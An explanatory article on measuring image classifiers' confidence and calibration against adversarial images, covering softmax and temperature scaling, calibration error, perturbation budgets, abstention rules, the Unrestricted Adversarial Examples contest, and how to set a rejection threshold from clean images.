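# Testing an Image Classifier's Confidence with Adversarial Images

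## How an image classifier reports confidence, and what an adversarial image is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, which might be cat, dog and fox, or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Along with the label, the network outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the label is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of systems that depend on this number. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network reports low confidence, and a diagnostic system should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. In both, a wrong label does limited harm as long as the confidence is low.

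An adversarial image is one that somebody has made, by a deliberate search, to produce a wrong label or a misleading confidence.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

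pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the confidence.

If a three-class network gives a photograph logits of 4.5 for cat, 2.2 for dog and 0 for fox, their exponentials are about 90, 9 and 1. These add up to 100, so the network reports "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, while widening the gap between two logits by 1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The calculation includes no check that the answer is right, so the three probabilities would add up to 1 even for a photograph of a bicycle.

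Temperature scaling is a small change to this step. Before applying softmax, one divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. For the photograph above:

| Class | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.5 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.619 |
| Dog | 2.2 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.264 |
| Fox | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.117 |

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as T grows they all approach 1/K. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and as T approaches 0 the top class's probability approaches 1. The top probability always falls as the temperature rises, by a theorem that goes back to 1965. The label never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) set out the theory and prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that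 never changes a label. Someone who sees only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

### Calibration and its error

Whether a confidence of 0.9 deserves belief depends on the classifier's record. A classifier is calibrated if, of all the labels it gives at confidence p, a fraction p is right:

P(label is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

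If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of images rather than a single image. One wrong label at 0.9 isn't evidence of a fault, since about one in ten such labels should be wrong.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n test images into M bins by their confidence (15 bins is a common choice), works out the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

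ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m. Take 200 images. The classifier labels 100 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, and it labels the other 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, and each bin holds half the images, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Suppose instead that the classifier had got all 100 of its 0.9-confidence labels right. The gap would still be 0.1 and the ECE still 0.05, but the classifier would now be underconfident. As *V-ECE* (2026) points out, a calibration error does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram does, because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The ECE can also mislead in other ways on attacked images.

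Experiments on confidence and on attacks keep returning to the same image collections:

- MNIST, handwritten digits in greyscale;
- SVHN, house numbers cropped from Google Street View;
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes;
- ImageNet, photographs of natural scenes in 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet, whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced part of this overconfidence to the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower that loss by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to do so. To correct the overconfidence, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest loss on a separate set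 of labelled images. This took little computation and reduced the ECE to 1.26% without changing any of the predicted labels.

Whether a classifier's confidence is too high or too low evidently varies with the model and the data, so a tester has to measure this on ordinary images before attacking anything. Modern networks were for some years described as overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the reverse in newer ImageNet models. ConvNeXt, which labels 86.2% of the test images correctly, had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low, and temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016. *ADS-C* (2026) still calls well-trained networks systematically overconfident and reports that a 56-layer ResNet gave its top class a median probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. That median does not by itself show overconfidence, because a confidence near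 1 is excessive only where accuracy falls short of it, and the labels in the more confident half of a test set may nearly all be right.

A temperature chosen on one set of images may also not suit another. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to set the temperature come from the same source as those the model classifies later. Hekler and colleagues tested temperature scaling on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. For a model called EVA, temperature scaling worsened the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction. Adversarial images, unlike these corruptions, are aimed at a particular classifier.

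### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded for every network they studied and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, labeled the altered versions of a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". They called such images adversarial examples, and the definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the model to give the wrong output.

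The 2013 paper found that networks were more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise. Noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correctly classified. Images made to fool one network also sometimes fooled others, even those trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to a single training run.

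In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why such small changes have such a large effect. A linear score multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so with weights of size 0.01 and ε at about 0.03, the score rises by almost 1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small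 changes to add up in the same way.

### How much the attacker may change

Some limit on the change is necessary, or an attacker could simply replace the cat with a dog. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for classifiers under attack, give the standard form. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and δ the change, or perturbation. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label for x + δ differs from y while the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget ε. The norm is the rule for measuring that size, and two norms dominate:

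- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the altered picture must still be a valid image and attack programs clip any value outside the range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

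RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR collections. The two norms allow quite different changes to an image. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by little more than 2/255, but an attacker may also use the whole budget on a single value and change it by half its range.

The sizes are conventions, chosen so that no permitted change alters the true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detection programs catch nearly all the images that the benchmark's attack produces at that setting. This objection matters more for predicting safety in use from a score than for comparing two classifiers at the same budget. In either case, a result means little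 without the norm and ε.

### What the attacker knows

Anyone reporting a test should also state how much access the attacker had to the classifier. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For an image classifier, that includes the weights, which the attacker can use to compute gradients. These show whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the classifier's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit images and read the labels or confidences that come back, like a customer of an online service. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker might know the network's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but according to NIST, researchers also study white-box attacks to learn how a system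 performs in the worst case.

Adversarial training means training a network on correctly labeled adversarial images that are generated anew against its current weights. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it as two nested problems, min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. The inner step finds the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss L largest, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to make the average of that worst loss small.

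### Whether the confidence gives a warning

A flipped label would be manageable if the confidence also fell, because the user could set a threshold below which the classifier would abstain or call in a person. In early tests, however, confidence often stayed high. Goodfellow and colleagues used a fast one-step attack to make a network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network got 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A threshold of 0.9 would have let many of these mistakes through. The changes to the MNIST digits were easy to see, since each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, but people can still read such digits without difficulty.

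An attack can also corrupt the confidence without changing the label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the calibration error of an ImageNet network from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any label. Resistance to label flips is therefore not enough to make confidence reliable. *CalCErt* (2026), on medical images, notes that a model may remain correct under attack while becoming arbitrarily over- or underconfident. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) recounts a 2015 finding that a search can also produce patterns that people see as noise but a network classifies as an object with high confidence.

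Good calibration on ordinary photographs does not show whether a classifier's confidence will be low enough to warn the user when an adversarial image is labelled wrongly. Labels given 90% confidence may be right nine times in ten, but that record comes from pictures that nobody picked to defeat the classifier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes adversarial inputs as "a setting in which confidence is deliberately misled". A tester has to make such images and measure the classifier's confidence on them.

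## What the classifier ought to report on an adversarial image

What the classifier ought to report on an adversarial image depends on what people see in the finished image. A tester needs to settle what the correct report would be before the attack begins, because confidence should drop only for some images. If someone slightly alters a photograph of a bird and the picture still shows a bird, the classifier is right to answer "bird" at 0.95, and a fall to 0.4 would make it less useful.

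### Pass conditions by kind of image

In the table below, abstaining means reporting a confidence below the threshold, whatever the label.

| Image | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph altered slightly to produce a wrong label | Correct label at high confidence, or abstention | Wrong label at high confidence |
| Image with no object of any class | Low confidence only | Any label at high confidence |
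| Strange but unambiguous photograph | Correct label, or abstention | Wrong label at high confidence |
| Photograph altered to shift the confidence, with the label still right | Confidence about as high as before | A large drop |

For slightly altered photographs, the aim is to catch wrong labels rather than attacks. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two versions of one CIFAR-10 network. After ordinary training, the network labelled only 0.22% of attacked images correctly, so nearly every attacked image was also mislabelled. After adversarial training, it labelled 53.58% correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would have discarded more right answers than wrong ones.

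Confidence did not reliably separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Pang and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of the correctly labelled images. Among the attacked images that passed it, accuracy was 0.18% for the ordinary network and 57.23% for the adversarially trained one. The probability given to the correct class would be a far better guide. When the confidence is above 1/2, that probability is above 1/2 if the classifier's label is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1. But a user can't compute it, because that requires the correct label, which only a tester has.

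An image with no object has no correct label, so the classifier should report low confidence in every class. Goodfellow and colleagues call such images "rubbish class" examples and want the classifier to spread its probability almost evenly, which means about 0.1 per class when there are ten classes. They counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. This cut-off doesn't work for a two-class softmax, because its top probability is never below 0.5. One MNIST network made errors on 98.35% of 10,000 images of random noise, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors.

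The condition can be met. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, which is confident only near a learned reference point for each class, and it made no errors on the noise. It mislabelled 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. However, its average confidence on ordinary digits was only 60.6%, and networks of this type generalise poorly.

### When abstaining should count as a pass

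If a classifier labels a slightly altered picture of a bird "bird" with confidence 0.4, it passes a test for dangerous mistakes because it abstains, but it fails a test for accurate confidence. If it labels 100 such pictures correctly at 0.4, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.6, and a person has to check 100 pictures unnecessarily. Whether the classifier should pass depends on how much trouble an abstention causes.

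Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to tests that don't penalize abstaining, because a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to step in. They examined a network trained by confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a method that teaches low confidence on attacked images. On MNIST, the network scored well on the usual measures with changes of up to 0.4 of the pixel range, and it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, a change of 0.02 or less made it abstain.

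Their remedy is to make the pass condition depend on the size of the change. The tester picks a fraction α of the perturbation budget ε. For changes up to αε, only the correct label passes. For larger changes, up to ε, abstaining passes too. With ε at 8/255 and α at 0.25, the classifier must correctly label every version of the photograph within 2/255 and may abstain on the rest. If α is 0, abstention passes on every altered image, and if α is 1, it never passes. An intermediate value seems a better default than either extreme, though the choice depends on the application.

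Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the option to abstain makes the test easier by less than it appears to. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or abstains. It can be turned into a classifier that never abstains within ε/2 of x and labels every image there correctly. When the original classifier abstains on one of these images, the new one searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the original accepts, and uses that label. The search must succeed because x itself is in range, and the label must be correct because any image the search finds lies within ε of x.

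The search is far too slow to use, but the proof offers a way to check published results. If a method is right or abstains on 90% of CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of up to 8/255, then there is a slow classifier that is right on 90% under perturbations of up to 4/255. The best known figure at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detection methods and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later attacks completely broke many of these detection methods.

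All of this assumes that the altered bird still looks like a bird. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested this assumption on a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using the standard attack budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Based on their answers, 727 no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class. In 39% of those, most of the human judges gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had effectively turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the 727 images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three judges from one team are a small panel, but the result is a good reason to have people look at an image before calling it a confident mistake. If they see no clear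 object, the classifier should report low confidence. If they see a clear object of another class, the label that was counted as an error may be correct.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

The clearest pass condition is that the classifier must never make a confident mistake. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes this condition for a contest in which defenders would submit classifiers and attackers would submit pictures to defeat them. Every valid picture shows either a bird or a bicycle, and the classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain".

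"Unrestricted" means that there is no perturbation budget. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which an attacker could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, paste pictures together or use a generative model. Such a picture has no original whose label it can inherit, so people have to label it. At least three judges would look at each submission, and it would be rejected unless all of them were certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it had to be real rather than a toy or a painting.

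The defence is broken if the classifier answers "bicycle" for even one picture that all the judges see as a bird. The classifier may abstain on every adversarial picture. To rule out classifiers that always abstain, the organisers also required a minimum performance on a private set of clean pictures, but they worded this rule inconsistently. In one passage they require 80% accuracy, and in another they require perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures, with abstention on at most 20%. A classifier that got 80 of 100 clean pictures right and 20 confidently wrong would satisfy only the first wording, so the second fits the contest's purpose better.

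Attackers would have the source code and the trained weights. Once the organisers had put prize money on a defence, it had to survive 90 days to win half the prize pool. Nobody can check every possible picture of a bird, so the contest relied on a period of paid attempts instead of a proof. A win would have shown that motivated people with full access had failed to find a confident mistake in that time, but not that none existed.

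The contest's organisers also discarded any image that the judges found ambiguous or not obvious, including random noise, to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. A classifier could therefore win and still label noise as a bicycle with full confidence.

The contest's warm-up used three fixed attacks: 1,000 pictures with small pixel changes, 1,000 with shifts and rotations, and 100 from a search that needs only the classifier's labels. Scores are accuracies at 80% coverage, which means the classifier labels 80% of the pictures and abstains on the rest. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's front page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists an undefended ImageNet network that scored 100% on clean pictures but 1.6% on the small pixel changes and 4.0% on the label-only search. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a network that scored 100% on all three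 attacks. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

They appear never to have launched it. Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects, updated its entry for *unrestricted adversarial examples* in December 2025 and still listed the last code change as 17 September 2020.

A perfect warm-up score is much weaker evidence than 90 days unbroken would have been. Brown and colleagues showed this themselves with an "uninteresting" defence that adds a little random noise to each picture and reports only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the label-only search tries to follow, and the rounded outputs hide the small changes in probability that the pixel attack relies on. The defence stopped both attacks without making the network any better at recognising birds.

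### Whether a confident mistake means bad calibration

One confident mistake would have eliminated a defender from the contest, but a single wrong label is not evidence of bad calibration. Neither is a collection of wrong labels if an attacker chose the images. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 ordinary photographs at a confidence of 0.99 and gets 9,900 right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. An attacker who keeps only the failures will have 100 photographs, all labeled wrongly at 0.99. The gap between confidence and accuracy on this collection is 0.99, although the classifier has not changed.

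Calibration depends on the probability that a classifier is correct, which in turn depends on which images appear and how often. The attacker changes that distribution. A classifier can also be miscalibrated without ever making a confident mistake. For example, if it labels every bird and bicycle correctly with a confidence of 0.8, its expected calibration error is 0.2.

A serious objection to this argument is that attackers who make small changes don't have to hunt for rare failures. Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried in 2013, and the attack that Pang and colleagues used cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.36% to 0.22%. If attackers were only finding the unlucky 1%, we would expect their attacks to work on about 1% of photographs.

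That expectation relies on intuitions from two or three dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

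They also proved a bound that holds for any classifier on these spheres. If the errors cover a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is near almost every point on the sphere. The bound holds for any set of points, so it also applies to the confident mistakes alone.

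*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) brings the argument closer to photographs by adding random noise to them. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where σ is the strength of the noise. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A classifier that reported 99% confidence on every noisy copy would be calibrated on them and still have an error well within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

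Real networks roughly followed the linear formula. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error, and an attack found one at 0.189. So adversarial images are about as close as you would expect from the error rate in noise.

It is still unclear how far high-dimensional geometry explains attacks on real classifiers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises proofs in which most correctly classified images lie close to an error region, and the change needed to reach it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may occupy a much more structured region. It concludes that the geometry is probably not the whole explanation.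 A nearby error also need not be a confident one. Two labels have equal probabilities at the boundary between them, so confidence there is at most 0.5, and an attacker has to change the image further to produce a confident mistake.

The geometric results show that an attack can succeed on nearly every photograph even when the classifier is well calibrated on photographs in general, so a high success rate alone does not prove bad calibration on ordinary images. But the objection is right that good calibration on ordinary images offers almost no protection against an attacker, which matters more to anyone facing one. A tester can choose photographs at random, run a fixed attack on each, and measure calibration error on the distribution of resulting images. That error can be very large, but it depends on both the classifier and the attack, so a different attack would give a different figure.

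Attacks may still help a tester find ordinary photographs on which a classifier's confidence is unreliable. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a network's predictions are more likely to be poorly calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. Training with softer target labels for those images improved calibration. An average over a whole test set can hide the problem, because overconfidence on some images can offset underconfidence on others that receive similar confidence. A tester can check for it by grouping the clean images by how small a change flips the predicted label and measuring calibration in each group.

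## Choosing the measure and fixing the threshold before the attack

After settling the pass conditions, a tester still has to summarize the results on a thousand attacked images in a few numbers. Several of the usual measures can rank a dangerous classifier above a safe one. Suppose models A and B label every clean test image correctly, and an attack makes both mislabel every image. A's mean confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.80, while B's falls from 0.90 to 0.60. B looks safer because its confidence falls more, but A abstains below 0.85 and B only below 0.50. A therefore rejects the typical attacked image, while B accepts it with a wrong label.

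The thresholds differ because the models' confidences on clean images differ. Nearly all of A's confidences are close to 0.99, so A can abstain below 0.85 and lose few correct answers. B's confidences vary more, so the same threshold would reject many clean images that B labels correctly. To interpret a fall in confidence, the tester therefore needs to know how many attacked images still pass that model's own threshold.

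### Mean confidence and histograms

An average also doesn't show how much the individual values vary. A's average of 0.80 could come from 100 images at 0.80, all of which A would reject, or from 60 images at 0.95 and 40 at 0.575, in which case A would accept 60 confident mistakes.

Raising the temperature is enough to lower the mean confidence. If a two-class network gives a clean image 0.99 and an attacked one 0.97, a temperature of 3 changes these values to 0.82 and 0.76, but the two images are no easier to tell apart. With two classes, changing the temperature never alters which of two images has the higher confidence. With more classes it can, because the top probability also depends on the lower logits, but the effect is small in practice. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 16 combinations of network and image collection. On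 average, a correct label had a higher softmax confidence than a wrong one 87.6% of the time, both before and after temperature scaling.

A histogram shows how confidence varies across images, which an average does not. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) draw one histogram for correctly labelled clean images and another for attacked images, with the threshold marked. On SVHN, an adversarially trained network was only slightly less confident on attacked images than on clean ones. A network trained with their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, gave most attacked images a confidence below its threshold.

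Such a pair of histograms can mislead if the second shows only successful attacks and both have the same total area. Attacks changed the label less often on the adversarially trained networks than on the others, and histograms of equal area would not show this difference. A tester should print the number of images beside each histogram and plot correctly and incorrectly labeled images separately.

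### Calibration measures when most labels are wrong

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in each bin of predictions. A strong attack may make every predicted label wrong. Accuracy is then 0 in every bin, so the gap in each bin is its average confidence, and the ECE is the mean confidence of the whole set. This is true for any choice of bins, including the equal-count bins that Emde and colleagues use.

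Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, call ECE values "hard to interpret" when accuracy is below 50%. They point out that a network can have a fairly low ECE even if it is wrong nearly all the time and less confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a network labels 20 of 100 attacked images correctly with confidence 0.21 and the other 80 wrongly with confidence 0.26. With 15 equal-width bins, all 100 images fall into the same bin, where the accuracy is 0.20 and the mean confidence is 0.25, so the ECE is only 0.05.

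Two simpler quantities make the problem visible. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence, o, as the mean confidence on wrong labels, and underconfidence, u, as the mean of 1 − confidence on right labels. If a is the accuracy, then

o × (1 − a) − u × a = mean confidence − a

and the ECE is at least as large as this difference, ignoring its sign. In the example, o is 0.26 and u is 0.79. The two terms are 0.208 and 0.158, which nearly cancel. Reporting o and u separately avoids the cancellation.

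The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, or KS error, does without bins. One sorts the n images from the lowest confidence to the highest and keeps a running total of the gaps between outcome and confidence. The KS error is the furthest that this total gets from zero:

KS = max over k of |(1/n) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (cᵢ − pᵢ)|

Here pᵢ is the confidence on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Images with equal confidence enter the running total together. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 labels right at confidence 0.70 and 61 of 100 right at 0.71. With 15 equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin, so their gaps between accuracy and confidence cancel and the ECE is 0. The running total reaches 0.05 after the first group, so the KS error is 0.05. But if every label is wrong, the total falls at each step, and the KS error is no more useful than the ECE because both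 equal the mean confidence.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between outcome and confidence. In the top-label version that Emde and colleagues use, it is

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ)²

Squaring each gap keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but the score mixes calibration with accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. One that is right 95% of the time with a constant confidence of 0.85 is underconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.058.

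ECE and the Brier score disagreed in the 2026 paper on perturbation consistency. Each of its seven main networks had a higher ECE on STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, than on CIFAR-10. But the average Brier score was much better on STL-10, at 0.077 against 0.198, because the networks were more accurate there. If every label is wrong, the Brier score is the mean of the squared confidences.

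These measures remain useful if the attack does not change the predicted labels. Accuracy then stays fixed, so any change in the score comes from the confidence.

### Curves that cover every threshold

Here, a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of correctly labelled clean images that pass and the share of successful adversarial images that pass. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend a ROC curve for any classifier that can abstain, to show how much clean accuracy the classifier loses at each threshold.

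Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation-consistency paper reported an average area of 0.370 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, where the attacked image nearly always had the higher confidence.

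Stutz and colleagues draw ROC curves but don't use the area under them as their measure, because much of it comes from thresholds that no user would accept. A threshold that rejects 30% of the correct answers on clean images contributes to the area just as one that rejects 1% does. Suppose every attacked image gets a confidence just above the lowest 5% of clean images. The area is 0.95, but a threshold that accepts 99% of clean images also accepts every attacked one. Now suppose that 60% of the attacked images score below all the clean ones and 40% score above them. The area is only 0.60, but the same threshold stops 60% of the attacked images.

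Their own results include milder cases. They trained several versions of their network on SVHN. The one with the largest area, 0.74, had an error rate under attack of 43.0% at the 99% threshold, compared with 32.8% for one with an area of 0.64.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot put forward a curve that is closer to the pass conditions in *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models*, which they submitted in 2018 to the ICLR conference of 2019. A success-failure curve plots two shares at each threshold:

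- success: clean images that the classifier labels correctly and accepts;
- failure: attacked images that the classifier labels wrongly and accepts.

At a threshold of 0, these are the ordinary accuracy and error rate under attack, and raising the threshold lowers both. One set of attacked images is enough for the whole curve if the attack finds the highest confidence in a wrong label that it can for each image, because the image then counts as a failure at every threshold up to that confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips would leave many wrong labels at low confidence and make high thresholds look safer than they are.

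Risk-coverage curves show the same trade-off from the user's side. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, plot selective risk, the error rate among the images that the classifier accepts, against coverage, the fraction of images it accepts. In their example, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a selective risk of about 5% if it accepts every image, but only about 0.5% if it accepts the 80% on which it is most confident. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages, so a smaller area is better.

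The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the images, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. High accuracy does not guarantee a good ranking. For EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet network, Galil and El-Yaniv draw the worst possible curve, in which every wrong label has a higher confidence than every right one. In that case, a user who accepted the most confident 22% of labels would get only wrong labels.

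On attacked images, the risk-coverage curve has two weaknesses. If a classifier mislabels every image, its risk is 1 at every coverage, even if it gives each image a confidence of 0.1 and would abstain on all of them. Fixing the coverage also requires setting the threshold from the attacked images, which a user does not have before the attack.

Models A and B show how far the measures can disagree. Suppose that each model's threshold accepts 99% of clean images, that 99.5% of A's clean confidences exceed 0.80, and that 97% of B's exceed 0.60. If A gives every attacked image exactly 0.80 and B gives each one exactly 0.60, the results are:

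| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in mean confidence | 0.19 | 0.30 | B |
| ECE and KS error | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| Brier score | 0.64 | 0.36 | B |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.97 | A, narrowly |
| Attacked images accepted with a wrong label | 0% | 100% | A |

### The 99% rule

The last row of the table depends on the tester's choice of threshold, τ. A tester who chose τ after seeing the attacked images could pick a convenient value for each attack, but a user has to choose one value without knowing what an attacker will send.

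Stutz and colleagues therefore set τ from clean images alone, so that the classifier accepts at least 99% of those it labels correctly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out some clean test images, and never attack them. Stutz and colleagues held out 1,000.
2. Drop the held-out images that the classifier labels wrongly, and sort the rest by confidence.
3. Set τ to the highest value that at least 99% of them reach. If 900 labels are right, the classifier may reject nine, so τ is the tenth-lowest confidence.
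4. Keep that τ for every attack on the classifier.

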